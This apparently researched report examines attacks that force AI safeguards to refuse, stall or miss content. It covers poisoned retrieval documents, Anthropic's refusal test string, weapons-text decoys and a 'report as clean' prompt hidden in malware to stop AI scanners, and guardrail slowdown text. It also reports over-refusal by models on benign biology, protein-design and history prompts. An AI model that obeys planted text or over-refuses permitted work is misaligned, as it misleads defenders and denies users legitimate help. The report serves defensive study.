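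Giving the assistant more documents to read is another defence that works against some attacks but not others. When Shafran and colleagues increased the number of documents from five to ten, jamming fell from 66% to 51% on one model and from 39% to 26% on another. For MutedRAG and TabooRAG, success rates generally rose with this number, because a longer list is more likely to include the planted document.

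Screening documents on upload avoids the need to run a check on every question, but it also makes errors. Li and colleagues set both upload screens to pass about 95% of clean passages, so a site that receives 10,000 honest uploads would reject about 500. The fake-news classifier cut TabooRAG's success rate by 23 percentage points on Natural Questions, 18 on HotpotQA and about 1 on MS MARCO, where the planted documents probably looked less like news. The plausibility screen cut it by no more than 4 points on any dataset. Few operators would accept losing 5% of honest contributions for so small a reduction.

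SecAlign, a promising defence against jamming, is not among the six defences. This training method, which stopped the poisoned Llama Guard updates in the previous section, reduced jamming from 25–60% to 5–20% in a test on 20 questions. But SecAlign targets planted instructions, so it may not help against TabooRAG, which uses none.

One defence uses a second model to check refusals. It takes the question, the retrieved documents and the refusal, and judges whether the documents justify refusing. This lowered the attack's success rate by less than 3 percentage points, because the planted document supplies the justification and the second model usually upholds the refusal.

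A re-check might do better if it repeated the question with each document left out in turn. If the assistant declined only when one document was present, the operator would know which one to examine. With five documents, this would take five extra runs per refusal. The operator still could not safely override the refusal automatically, because a genuine document may also contain a good reason not to answer, such as a court order that protects someone's identity.

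## Have attackers exploited refusals outside the laboratory?

By 2026, people outside research laboratories were planting text to make AI models refuse. Site owners tried to keep Claude from reading their pages by adding a test string that Anthropic had published. Malware authors put passages about weapons into their code, apparently so that AI tools would stop analysing it. The test string clearly worked. There is evidence that the weapons text can stop some models, but none that it helped an attack on a real victim succeed.

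### The test string that stopped Claude

Developers who build on Claude need to check that their software handles refusals, preferably without writing a prompt that breaks the rules. By September 2025, Anthropic's public documentation included a test string for this purpose, a long fixed sequence of characters that made Claude refuse whenever a developer sent it. The refusal came with no message for the user, so developers could check whether their software supplied one.

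The string also worked when it was outside the user's prompt. Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, lists places where an attacker could put it, including web forms, documents that an assistant retrieves, error logs and shared chats. The forced-refusal attacks in the previous two sections required the attacker to search for suitable wording or write a document for a particular question. Here the attacker could copy the string from the developer's website and use it against any question.

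One copy of the string could also block every later request in a service that stores conversations and resends them, because the string stayed in the conversation history. Frichette warns that an attacker could use this to halt automated code review or the sorting of support tickets. A user could also put the string in their own session to escape an automated compliance check. Olejnik similarly warns in *Hard-stopping AI agent pipelines with prompt-level kill switches* that an AI auditor that stops before using any tools collects no evidence, and that the record can look like a normal completion.

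These are warnings about what could happen, and the best-documented real use is milder. A blogger who writes as Aphyr added the string to every page of a personal website in response to a flood of AI-generated spam. When Aphyr then asked Claude about a page that contained the string, the chat paused with a notice that Claude Sonnet 4.5's safety filters had flagged it. However, Claude often used a stored copy of a page instead of downloading it again, so the change would take days to work, and the string worked only in one kind of page formatting. Aphyr did not report whether the spam decreased.

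The site owner forced Claude to refuse but changed only their own pages, and the user lost only access to that site through Claude. Putting the same string in a company's shared ticket system would have been sabotage. Frichette also lists one sighting of the technique in malware, without describing it.

Frichette reports that Anthropic had patched the behaviour by May 2026, and the string no longer appears in Anthropic's documentation on refusals. Operators can easily delete a fixed string from incoming text, and the developer can disable it. Text that resembles a request for help with a weapon is much harder to deal with, because safeguards are supposed to react to it.

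### Weapons text in the June malware

In June 2026, security companies found such text in a supply-chain attack, in which attackers hide malware in software components that developers install. The campaign, known as Shai-Hulud, Miasma and Hades, spread through npm and PyPI, the main public collections of JavaScript and Python packages. Socket's *Mini Shai-Hulud, Miasma, and Hades Worms Target Bioinformatics and MCP Developers* counts 471 affected package versions. The malware searched developers' computers for passwords and access keys, including those for cloud services and for publishing packages.

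In the Python packages that Socket examined, the malicious JavaScript file began with a comment containing fake instructions to an AI system and material likely to trigger safety policies. Computers skip comments when they run a program, so the text did not affect the malware. According to the blog post *A JavaScript Comment That Made AI Security Scanners Give Up on Analysis* (2026), the comment filled 99 lines with text about biological and nuclear weapons, and the malware started on line 101.

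Socket inferred the comment's purpose from its design, and no one has published an account from the attackers. The inference is reasonable because the comment has no function in the program and a human analyst would scroll past it. Socket expected the trick to work only on "weak pipelines" that give a language model the start of a file without marking it as untrusted. Possible effects it lists include refusal, confusion, and a verdict reached before the model gets to the malware. Older detection methods still work, such as searching code for known patterns or watching what a program does when it runs.

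The decoy did not prevent quick detection in at least one part of the campaign. Endor Labs' *Shai-Hulud "Hades" Wave Hits Six PyPI Bioinformatics Packages via Stolen Tokens* reports that attackers published six malicious packages in under a minute on 8 June, and that the company quarantined all six within 30 minutes. One warning sign, which anyone can notice without reading the file, was that the attackers had uploaded Python packages with a JavaScript tool.

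It is less clear how well AI scanners handled the decoy. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) quoted Socket's findings in *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis*, and a reader asked whether the decoy had failed to stop Socket's own AI scanner. Socket's report describes how the scanner recognised one malicious package, but that package did not include the file containing the decoy, so the report does not answer the question.

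It is also unclear who added the text. The Hacker News' *Russia-Aligned UAC-0099 Plants Nuclear Weapon Prompt in Malware to Disrupt AI Analysis* (2026) reports that researchers linked earlier waves of the campaign to a criminal group called TeamPCP. But the malware's source code leaked, so other groups could have produced anything that appeared after 12 May.

### Which models finished the analysis

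The only direct test of the June decoy comes from the security company JFrog. In *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away*, Cohen (2026) asked several models to analyse one file from the campaign. He used chat windows, programming interfaces (APIs), the coding agent Claude Code, and a model running locally.

| Model | Result |
|---|---|
| Claude | Blocked in every set-up |
| Gemini | Blocked through the API, but finished in the chatbot |
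| ChatGPT | Finished |
| DeepSeek | Finished |
| Qwen, run locally | Finished |

The models that finished identified both the hidden malware and the planted text. The blocked ones were apparently reaching the same conclusion. As Cohen watched replies appear on the screen, the model pointed out the suspicious code and the planted text before a refusal replaced the whole answer. This suggests that a separate classifier stopped the analysis, rather than the assistant's own trained refusal. If so, a more capable model would not have helped, because the classifier would have cut off its answer too.

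A developer building a scanner who tried the file in Gemini's chatbot would have concluded that the model could handle it, then found that the API blocked the same file. A chatbot test is therefore a poor guide to how a model will behave inside another product.

The test is too small to rank the developers. It used a single file, Cohen does not report repeated runs, and he notes that the results depend on how each company had configured its service at the time. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen resisted this text, but different wording might have stopped them, because the experiments on Llama Guard and GPT-4o showed that a passage that works against one safeguard often fails against another.

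Cohen contrasts the weapons text with the usual kind of planted text, which tells an AI scanner to report that a file is safe. The same campaign apparently used both. According to ESET, a Slovak security company, another firm found a prompt in the campaign that told any model reading the file to ignore the malicious code and report the package as clean. That prompt works only if the model obeys the attacker, while the weapons text works if the safeguard follows its developer's policy. Training a model to ignore planted instructions would therefore not necessarily protect against the weapons text.

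### An attack on a target in Ukraine

The next known case became public in late August 2026, when ESET announced on X that it had found a similar decoy in a script used against a target in Ukraine. ESET, which published a longer article in September, attributed the script to UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group that usually attacks transport and energy organisations. Help Net Security's *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware* (2026) adds that the group has previously passed targets on to Sandworm, a hacking unit linked to Russian military intelligence.

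The script was designed to install MATCHBOIL, a program the group uses to deliver more malware. One of the script's comments contained a request for help building a nuclear weapon. ESET called the technique GuardBreaker and described it as a very simple form of prompt injection, meant to make an AI scanner stop before it reached the malicious code.

ESET concluded that the group was allowing for the possibility that the target's defences included an AI system. As evidence, it noted that the group's malware had recently also checked for IDA and Wireshark, two programs that analysts use to examine software and network traffic. The group clearly thinks about how defenders work. But adding a comment takes almost no effort, so the group may have included the text just in case an AI scanner read it, without knowing anything about this target's defences.

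ESET did not report that the target used a scanner or that the decoy stopped one. No other source shows how often such decoys have worked on real victims. The published cases can't show this because they include only malware that someone found, and a file that a decoy successfully hid might never have been reported.

The technique is nevertheless spreading. ESET describes another npm package whose author repeated one phrase tens of thousands of times before the malicious code, apparently to fill the limit on how much text a model can read at once. By October 2026, there were enough such cases that *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026), a survey from Cisco's security research group Talos, gave them a general name, "AI-analysis evasion".

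A decoy can also make a malicious file easier to detect. Defenders can easily search for a long passage about nuclear weapons at the top of a JavaScript file, and Cohen recommends treating any text written to manipulate an analyst as evidence against the file. An attacker who expects human analysts or simple pattern rules may do better without a decoy. A decoy makes most sense against a defender whose first, and perhaps only, check is a language model.

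### How a false block becomes a miss

Like the email service in the second section, a malware scanner that fails open lets a malicious file through when the model refuses to analyze it, because the software around the model treats "no verdict" as "nothing found". The number of malicious files that get through then depends mostly on how often the decoy triggers a refusal.

Suppose the scanner misses a share *m* of malicious files when it completes its analysis, and a decoy prevents a verdict on a share *r* of them. If the scanner fails open, its overall miss rate is

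r + (1 − r) × m

With invented values of 5% for *m* and 80% for *r*, the miss rate is 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.05, or 81%. A model whose verdicts were always right would still miss 80% if it refused as often. If the scanner instead holds back every file without a verdict, 0.20 × 0.05, or 1%, of the malicious files get through. In this example, how the software handles refusals affects the miss rate far more than the model's accuracy does.

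A company can unintentionally build a scanner that fails open. As the first section explained, a classifier refusal from Claude reaches the developer's software as a successful response. Anthropic warns that this also happens when a company sends requests in a batch, where a refused request comes back marked "succeeded". If a program checks for errors and then searches the reply for the word "malicious", it will find neither in a refusal and will approve the file.

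Cohen recommends treating a refusal as a missing result and sending the file to another kind of check, such as static analysis (examining code without running it), a sandbox (running the program in isolation to see what it does), or human review. Several warning signs in the JFrog sample could be detected without AI. For example, the package was supposed to contain only type definitions, which describe data and do nothing by themselves, yet it ran code as soon as someone installed it.

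*A JavaScript Comment That Made AI Security Scanners Give Up on Analysis* recommends that operators treat a refusal as a high-priority warning. This is sensible for deciding which files to examine first, but a refusal alone is weak evidence of malice. The six packages that Endor Labs quarantined were based on real bioinformatics tools. Legitimate packages of this kind may mention pathogens or toxins, so a strict biology filter might refuse to analyse them too.

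Some other remedies help less than they might seem to:

- **Removing comments before the model sees the file.** This would have taken out the text in the Socket and ESET cases. But as a reader of Schneier's blog pointed out, an attacker can put text elsewhere, such as in the names of variables, which the scanner can't drop so easily.
- **Retrying with another model.** Anthropic recommends sending refused requests to a second Claude model. That may work for ordinary false blocks, but Claude failed on this file in every set-up that Cohen tried, so a model from another developer would be a safer choice.
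- **Approved access for security professionals.** Anthropic and OpenAI both relax their cyber restrictions for verified defenders. The decoys were about nuclear and biological weapons, so a relaxed cyber filter might make no difference.

ESET concludes more broadly that no single language model should have sole authority to declare code safe. Its head of AI, Juraj Janosik, told Help Net Security that some other layers of defence may be cheaper and more reliable than complex AI models. ESET sells layered security products, so it has an interest in this advice, but the arithmetic above supports it. A second check that doesn't react to the decoy can catch the malware even if the model refuses every time.

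### Failing open and failing closed

Anyone who runs a service with a safeguard has to decide what happens when the safeguard returns no usable verdict. The right choice depends on whether blocking harmless content or allowing harmful content does more damage, and on who can cause each mistake.

| Service | If it fails open | If it fails closed |
|---|---|---|
| Malware scanner | An unexamined file reaches users | The file waits, even if it is harmless |
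| Public chatbot | The user gets an answer that no classifier has approved | The user gets no answer |
| Agent | The agent takes an action that nothing has reviewed | The agent stops, perhaps in the middle of a task |

For a malware scanner, failing closed is usually better, provided that another check follows. A short delay to a software update rarely does much harm, while one missed malicious file can expose a company's passwords. But an attacker can flood the queue of files waiting for the second check. Suppose a scanner handles 100,000 harmless files a day and the model refuses 0.1% of them, leaving 100 for the second check. An attacker who uploads 10,000 harmless files containing a decoy would raise that number to about 10,100. If people do the second check, they could fall so far behind that the company starts releasing files unchecked. An automated second check, such as a sandbox,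 is much harder to overwhelm.

A public chatbot is different because the user is asking for an answer, and withholding it can prevent harm. Cohen accepts that a refusal is usually right when a stranger asks a chatbot to explain live malware. The chatbot's operator still has to plan for a classifier that crashes or takes too long. If the chatbot then answers anyway (fails open), an attacker can get past the classifier by crashing it instead of fooling it. If the chatbot refuses (fails closed), a failure that affects one user does little harm, but a fault in a classifier that serves everyone takes the whole chatbot down. An operator worried about the most dangerous subjects would accept that risk and fail closed.

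No single policy suits every action an agent takes. Skipping the safety check may be acceptable before opening another web page, but not before making a payment. Stopping can also do damage, for example when an agent has deleted the old copy of a file but not yet saved the new one. A sensible operator would sort actions by how easily they can be reversed, and require a verdict from the check before any that can't be undone.

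### A guardrail that takes too long

An attacker can force this choice even if the guardrail never refuses. *From Shield to Target* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied language-model guardrails that write out an analysis before each verdict. Companies use such guardrails to approve an agent's actions, and the agent must wait for each verdict. The attacker plants text on a web page or in a document to make the guardrail's analysis extremely long.

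Earlier attacks of this sort gave the model an unrelated puzzle to solve. They barely worked on guardrails, which treated the puzzle as material to inspect and wrote at most 1.2 times as much as usual. Zhou and colleagues instead planted text that resembled the guardrail's checklist. The guardrail treated it as part of its task and worked through every item, often repeatedly.

The researchers developed the text on one open guardrail model and tested it on that model and seven others. Across three sets of agent tasks, the text made the guardrails produce 13 to 63 times as much reasoning as harmless text of the same length did. The commercial models tested were Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 3 Flash. All three are small, and the first two were already old by 2026, so the test provides little evidence about the largest current models.

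In tests with working agents, planting the text in a message between cooperating agents caused an average delay of 8 times the normal time. In the worst case, a single check took more than 12 minutes, 148 times the normal time. The attack also delayed agents that had never read the planted text. In one arrangement, four agents shared a guardrail, and while it dealt with the affected agent, the others waited between 113 and 146 seconds.

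### What a time limit does

Zhou and colleagues tested the obvious defence, a time limit. They built a mock online shop, hid the text on its pages and gave a web agent ten shopping tasks. In two of the four conditions, the guardrail had 30 seconds for each check. If it ran out of time, the system either allowed or blocked the action.

| Condition | Tasks completed | Checks that timed out |
|---|---:|---:|
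| No attack | 5 of 10 | 0 |
| Attack, allow after 30 seconds | 6 of 10 | 17 |
| Attack, block after 30 seconds | 3 of 10 | 34 |

When the system failed open, the agent did better by one task than it had without an attack, a difference that could easily be chance. But it also filled in payment details and bought something in a task where 10 of the checks had timed out. When the system failed closed, it blocked 34 of the agent's 55 actions, so the planted text denied the user the service just as a forced refusal would have.

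(The remaining condition had no 30-second limit. The agent completed four tasks, and the average check took 35 seconds instead of 1.3.)

The attack can succeed even if the guardrail gives the right verdict, because the verdict comes much too late. But it also caused wrong verdicts as a side effect. In a test with a coding agent, the guardrail rated none of the agent's actions as high-risk before the attack, but wrongly rated some legitimate actions as high-risk after it. In the system of cooperating agents, a guardrail that had used up its text allowance let through malicious content that it would normally have blocked. So the same text can cause a delay, a false block or a miss, depending on the guardrail and the rule for timeouts.

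A filter that screens for injected instructions did not help. It put the probability that the planted text was an injection below 0.1%, presumably because the text reads like an ordinary safety analysis. Zhou and colleagues also argue that a more capable guardrail would be no safer, because it follows the planted checklist more faithfully. Their results on this are mixed. On the mock shop's pages, DeepSeek-R1, a model built for reasoning, took about 7 times as long as usual, while the simpler GPT-4o mini took about 28 times as long. Part of the gap may arise because DeepSeek-R1 reasons at length even without an attack, so the same delay is a smaller multiple of its normal time.

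Guardrails trained to give short answers were harder to slow down. ShieldAgent, which checks the actions of agents that control a desktop computer, normally writes a brief analysis and then stops. The researchers could slow it only by forcing it to keep writing past that point, which raised the delay to about 14 times the normal one. An attacker who can only plant text on a page or in a file cannot do this. Llama Guard and similar guardrails should also be hard to slow down because they give their verdict in the first word, although the template attacks showed that added text can easily make Llama Guard give the wrong verdict.

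## Why does a low false-positive rate not show resistance to forced refusals?

Testers measure a safeguard's false-positive rate on requests that no attacker has tampered with, so the rate leaves out refusals that an attacker forces. For example, Anthropic published a test string that reliably stopped Claude. Ordinary users had no reason to type it, so it would have had almost no effect on a rate measured on their requests.

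Researchers measure over-refusal either with harmless prompts that look risky or with real traffic. Both methods find ordinary mistakes, but neither involves an attacker.

### Harmless prompts that look risky

Everyday test questions trigger few false blocks because most don't resemble anything dangerous. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) reports that two jailbreak defences kept the average refusal rate below 1% on science, maths and programming questions. The same defences raised the refusal rate by 8 and 16 percentage points on XSTest, a set of safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones.

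XSTest was the first benchmark made for this purpose. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) reports that XSTest's creators wrote its 250 safe prompts by hand in ten categories, so the labels rest on their own judgement. Language models wrote OR-Bench's 80,000 prompts, also in ten categories, and screened out the ones that seemed truly harmful. OR-Bench-Hard is a subset of prompts that earlier models often refused. Language models also wrote the prompts in FalseReject, but people checked its test set.

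Automatic screening can hide the errors that a benchmark is meant to find. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) describes a typical procedure for making training data. A model writes short prompts of 18 kinds, such as figures of speech that sound violent, and a guard model called WildGuard removes any that it classifies as harmful. A second filter removes prompts that the model under training didn't answer. This is reasonable for training data, but a benchmark made this way couldn't reveal WildGuard's own false positives, because WildGuard would already have removed them. Some researchers therefore check prompts by hand. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), for example, tested on 962 OR-Bench prompts left after manual filtering.

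Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, sent the prompts of ten public benchmarks to six models in August 2026. A reply counted as a refusal only if two judge models from other companies agreed that it was one. The table gives the percentage of harmless prompts that each of four models refused and, for Claude Opus 5, the percentage that Anthropic's classifier stopped.

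| Benchmark | Prompts | Opus 5, classifier | Opus 5, own refusal | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| XSTest | 250 | 1.2% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 0.4% | 1.6% |
| OR-Bench-Hard | 1,319 | 17.4% | 6.2% | 9.9% | 19.3% | 32.8% |
| FalseReject | 1,187 | 13.0% | 15.7% | 26.3% | 27.1% | 45.2% |
| EVOREFUSE | 582 | 10.1% | 2.2% | 5.7% | 5.0% | 11.9% |

XSTest is now too easy to separate current models, but FalseReject still separates them clearly. The table also shows why a tester should examine the whole service, not just the assistant. On OR-Bench-Hard, the classifier accounted for 73.7% of the prompts that Opus 5 failed to answer. Opus 5's own refusal rate there was the lowest of the six models, so leaving out the classifier would make it look unusually permissive.

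The measured refusal rate also depends on how refusals are counted. Across all the prompts Jordan tested, including harmful ones, a search for stock refusal phrases gave GPT-5 mini a refusal rate of 32.8%, while the judges gave it 20.9%, because the model often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers. Opus 5 tends to refuse conversationally, so the phrase search undercounted its refusals, giving 7.0% compared with the judges' 11.5%.

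A good score on one set of prompts may not carry over to another. After Xue and colleagues retrained a version of Llama 3 to reduce over-refusal, it refused 1% of school maths problems but still refused 59% of the prompts in OR-Bench-Hard. *SSP-Bench* (2026) generates new prompts instead of reusing a fixed list. Models' scores on XSTest were little help in predicting which models would refuse these prompts, because the correlation between the two sets of scores was weak and negative.

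Newer benchmarks also measure unnecessary refusals beyond typed questions. In *AOR-Bench* (2026), which tests models that take audio, Qwen3-Omni refused 48.8% of harmless queries and MiMo-V2-Omni 45.4%. *BLINDSPOT* (2026) tests agents that use tools over many steps. Its judge decides whether a refusal was unnecessary or whether a policy or a missing approval justified it. This matters because the same action may be fine for one user and forbidden for another.

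### Block rates on real traffic

Real traffic gives a better estimate of what users experience, because most of it is far from the boundary of what a safeguard allows. *PGuard* (2026) describes a guardrail for text and images. On XSTest and OR-Bench, versions of the guardrail wrongly blocked between 6.1% and 15.4% of prompts on average. They blocked 3.7% to 5.1% of queries in harmless text traffic, and 0.1% to 0.6% in harmless traffic that included images or other media. The same design can therefore have a false-positive rate of 0.1% or 15%, depending on the requests. Cunningham and colleagues' system flagged an even lower share of queries in production, 0.05%, and that figure includes correct flags.

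Developers also test models on their own prompts. In 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.1 refused 0.08% of a set of benign requests, with a margin of error about as large. In July 2026, it reported that Opus 5 had one of the lowest over-refusal rates among recent models. That fits Jordan's results if the claim covers only the model's own refusals. For Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin and expects the classifiers to keep blocking some benign requests. Anthropic says these classifiers cause fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch but are still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's.

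### An average and a maximum

All of these tests use prompts chosen or collected without regard to the safeguard's weaknesses. An attacker can study the safeguard before choosing the text.

Let *f(u)* be 1 if the safeguard blocks the harmless request *u* and 0 if it allows it. Let *g* be a piece of text that the attacker is able to add. Then

false-positive rate = average of f(u) over harmless requests

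worst forced-refusal rate = maximum over g of the share of requests with f(u) = 0 for which f(u + g) = 1

The false-positive rate is an average over the requests users happen to send, while resistance to forced refusals depends on the most damaging text an attacker can use, however rare that text is in normal use. If a certain phrase makes a classifier block any request but occurs in only one of every ten million ordinary requests, it adds 0.00001 percentage points to the false-positive rate. An attacker who can put that phrase into a template or a shared document can still block every request that includes the template or document.

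Experiments have found gaps almost this wide, with filters that rarely blocked unaltered requests blocking most of the altered ones. In one of Shi and colleagues' tests, altered pictures raised block rates from under 1% to over 75%. Text added by Zhang and colleagues made Llama Guard 3 block more than 97% of harmless requests.

Nobody can compute the maximum, because there are too many possible texts to try. A tester can only report the result for the best text that a particular search found, which is a lower bound. A successful search therefore proves that a safeguard is weak, but a failed one doesn't prove that it is strong, because a different search or more effort might succeed.

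EVOREFUSE, the last benchmark in the table, is the closest to an attack. It used an evolutionary search, which repeatedly alters prompts and keeps the most effective ones, to find harmless requests that models refuse. But it ran the search on earlier models, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro refuse only 5% to 6% of these requests. An attacker would run a new search on the current safeguard. EVOREFUSE also produces complete requests, whereas in a forced-refusal attack the victim writes the request and the attacker can only add to it.

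Over-refusal benchmarks can still show that a model is vulnerable to forced refusals. A model that refuses a third of risky-looking prompts is probably reacting to wording, and an attacker may be able to plant the same wording in someone else's request. A low score is much weaker evidence that the model is resistant, because it may react just as strongly to wording that the benchmark doesn't contain.

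### How many successes does an attacker need?

Even when testers measure how often attacks force refusals, they can't compare that rate with a bypass rate to decide which attack is more dangerous, because the two attackers need different numbers of successes.

Someone trying to get dangerous information can fail all day and still win once. If each attempt succeeds with a probability of 1% and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts is

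1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

Now suppose an attacker plants text that causes a false block 1% of the time, and users send 200 requests that include it. About two requests fail and 198 get an answer. Most users would notice nothing, and the others could probably get their answer by asking in a different way. To deny people a chatbot, an attacker has to block most of what they ask. (An attacker who wants to suppress the answer to one particular question needs to block only that question, but has to do it nearly every time someone asks.)

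Agents are a different matter, because one task can involve many checks and a single block may end it. If a planted text causes a block at 5% of checks, and a task has 20 independent checks, the share of tasks that the attacker stops is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

To stop half of all tasks, an attacker would need a 50% block rate if each task is checked once, but only 3.4% per check if each task is checked 20 times. Weidener and colleagues point out that in automated biology research, where software chains several design steps together, a refusal at one step ends the whole run.

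Both calculations assume independence, which is often wrong. Jordan took harmless or debatable prompts that a model had refused and sent each one four more times. Opus 5 refused at least once and answered at least once on 10.1% of them, compared with 1.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 15.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Jordan treats these as rough estimates because a looser way of handling disputed replies raises them to between about 22% and 35%. Even with the higher figures, the outcome usually depends much more on the prompt than on chance.

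A bypass attacker who sends the same failed prompt 200 times will therefore usually do much worse than 87%. Similarly, the victim of a forced refusal will often fail by pressing "retry" while the planted text is still there. If all 20 checks on an agent's task read the same passage and always agree, the attack stops 5% of tasks, not 64%. Real tasks probably fall in between, because the passage stays in the agent's history while the action under review changes. Testers should measure the share of complete tasks that an attack stops, instead of calculating it from the rate for a single check.

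### What a forced-refusal figure must state

A figure such as "the attack blocked 55% of requests" is almost impossible to interpret alone. A reader needs at least four other facts.

- The baseline without an attack. Suppose a safeguard blocks 100 of 1,000 harmless requests before the attack and 550 after it, including the same 100. The block rate is then 55%, the increase is 45 percentage points, and the share of previously allowed requests that the attack blocked is 450 out of 900, or 50%. All three are legitimate figures, but only the last is an attack success rate in the sense used so far. Testers should also run the baseline several times. Some requests get mixed verdicts without any interference, and a single run would credit the attacker with refusals that happened by chance.
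- Whether abstentions and partial answers count. The success rates for TabooRAG, for instance, include replies of "I don't know". Weidener and colleagues show how much such choices can matter even with no attacker. Across 19 models, they found refusals in 20.0% of replies to benign biology prompts, but 38.0% when they also counted answers that left out substantial parts. A hand-over to a weaker model needs a rule as well, since the user does get an answer.
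- How much text the attacker added, and where. Llama Guard was far easier to trigger with text at the end of a request than at a random place inside it. A result for text at the end tells an operator little about a passage in the middle of a long document.
- Whether one text works on all requests or only on one. An attacker with 100 documents, each of which blocks its own question, can suppress 100 known questions. An attacker with one text that blocks 100 unrelated questions can probably block many that nobody has asked yet. Both might report "100 out of 100". To support the stronger claim, testers have to try the text on requests that they didn't use to develop it.

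An evaluation should also state what access the attacker had, because someone who can only send queries to the safeguard may be unable to produce text that was made using a copy of it. Together, these details let a reader tell whether a figure describes an attack made by breaking into a company's configuration or by posting a comment on a public web page.

### Groups and professions hidden by the average

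A low overall false-positive rate can also hide false blocks that fall mainly on a few people. Suppose a service blocks half of the harmless requests from biologists, who send 2% of the traffic, and 0.1% of everyone else's. Its overall false-positive rate is about 1.1%. Most users would rarely notice the filter, but the biologists would have to find another service.

This example is invented, but some real differences are larger. Weidener and colleagues wrote protein-design tasks and changed only the protein and the organism it came from. A task counted as benign if its target was a human protein with no biosecurity flag in public databases. In May 2026, twelve of the 19 models refused less than 5% of the benign tasks, including four that refused none. GPT-5.5 refused 57.9%, Claude Opus 4.7 refused 76.6%, and Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, refused the most, at 91.5%.

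Refusal rates also varied with the kind of work. The four Claude models refused 10.1% of benign tasks about predicting a protein's structure but 83.6% of those about designing enzymes. These figures are from before Anthropic retrained Fable 5's biology classifier in August, so they don't describe its current service. They are also for API access, where refusals may come from a classifier, the model or both.

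Security work shows a similar pattern on a smaller scale. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that, on cyber-related coding tests, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones. In *SSP-Bench*, models refused an average of 16.3% of harmless questions about hate and discrimination and 13.3% of those about sensitive history or politics, compared with 3.3% of those about illegal activities. Historians and people who study discrimination would be refused much more often than the overall average.

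Whether a request is refused can also depend on which people it mentions. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 open models, most of them small or several years old. On ToxiGen, a collection of statements about demographic groups, Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.6% of benign prompts overall, but 11.5% of those about Latino people and 16.3% of those about Jewish people. In one case, a related Llama model refused to respond to a person who had written only that they were proud to be Jewish.

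Such differences could arise because prompts about one group are worded more provocatively than prompts about another. Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, avoided that problem by putting the names of 41 groups into the same 800 templates. Among the religious groups, all the models they tested, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, refused prompts about Jews and Muslims most often and prompts about Taoists least often. The prompts were harmful, so developers would want most of these refusals, and the models are now old. But since only the group's name changed, the experiment shows that the name alone can affect whether a model refuses.

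A forced-refusal attacker may be able to exploit uneven errors. If a classifier already scores enzyme designers' requests close to its threshold, a short and fairly innocent passage might push them over it while leaving most other users unaffected. This is an inference from how thresholds work and has not been tested. Huang and colleagues did show that an attacker can single out one subject by a different method, poisoning the classifier. An operator who looked only at the average across all traffic could easily miss either attack, so false-block rates need to be broken down by subject, profession and group, both with and without an attacker.

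## Does a stricter filter become easier to turn against its users?

An operator makes a filter stricter by lowering the score at which it blocks a request. The filter then catches more harmful requests, but an attacker also doesn't have to raise a harmless request's score as far to get it blocked. How much easier this makes the attack depends on how well the classifier separates harmful from harmless requests and how far the attacker can move a score.

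### Two attacks on one threshold

The following model uses invented numbers and does not describe any real classifier. Scores are normally distributed (they follow a bell curve), with a mean of 0 for harmless requests, a mean of 4 for harmful ones, and a standard deviation of 1 for both. A bypass attacker can lower a harmful request's score by 1.5, and a forced-refusal attacker can raise a harmless request's score by the same amount.

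Let T be the threshold, s the distance between the two means and a the attacker's shift. Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. Then

false blocks under attack = Φ(a − T)

misses under attack = Φ(T + a − s)

and setting a to 0 gives the rates without an attack.

| Threshold | False blocks | Misses | False blocks under attack | Misses under attack |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
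| 3 | 0.1% | 15.9% | 6.7% | 69.1% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 2.3% | 30.9% | 30.9% |
| 1 | 15.9% | 0.1% | 69.1% | 6.7% |

Lowering the threshold from 2 to 1 cuts the misses under attack from 30.9% to 6.7%, but raises the false blocks under attack from 30.9% to 69.1%. The stricter filter would have blocked some of those harmless requests even without an attack. Among the harmless requests it would otherwise have allowed, the attack gets 63% blocked, compared with 29% at the higher threshold.

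Moving the threshold therefore makes one attack harder and the other easier. Separating the means further or limiting how far the attacker can move a score helps against both. If the means were 6 apart instead of 4, a threshold of 3 would hold both error rates under attack to 6.7%. If the means stayed 4 apart but the attacker could move a score by only 0.5, a threshold of 2 would give the same rates. With the threshold halfway between the means, each error rate under attack is Φ(a − s/2), where a is the attacker's shift and s is the separation, so reducing a by 1 has the same effect as increasing s by 2.

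An operator might reduce how far an attacker can shift the classifier's score by limiting what the classifier reads. For example, a classifier that checks an agent's actions could read the user's messages and the proposed action but not web pages or documents, so a passage planted in them could not raise the score directly. But reducing an attacker's influence can also reduce the separation between the scores of harmful and harmless requests. This seems to have happened with the two jailbreak defences in the template experiments on Llama Guard, which weakened the attack but made the safeguards much worse at telling harmful from harmless requests.

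In this model, an operator who worries about jailbreaks would choose a stricter threshold, which makes forced-refusal attacks considerably easier. Suppose 0.1% of requests are harmful, and a miss does 10,000 times as much harm as a false block. Without attackers, total harm is lowest at a threshold of about 1.42, where the filter blocks 7.7% of harmless requests. If every harmful request comes from a bypass attacker who lowers its score by 1.5, the best threshold falls to about 0.33, and the filter blocks 37% of harmless requests. At that threshold, a forced-refusal attacker could get 88% of harmless requests blocked, compared with 53% at 1.42.

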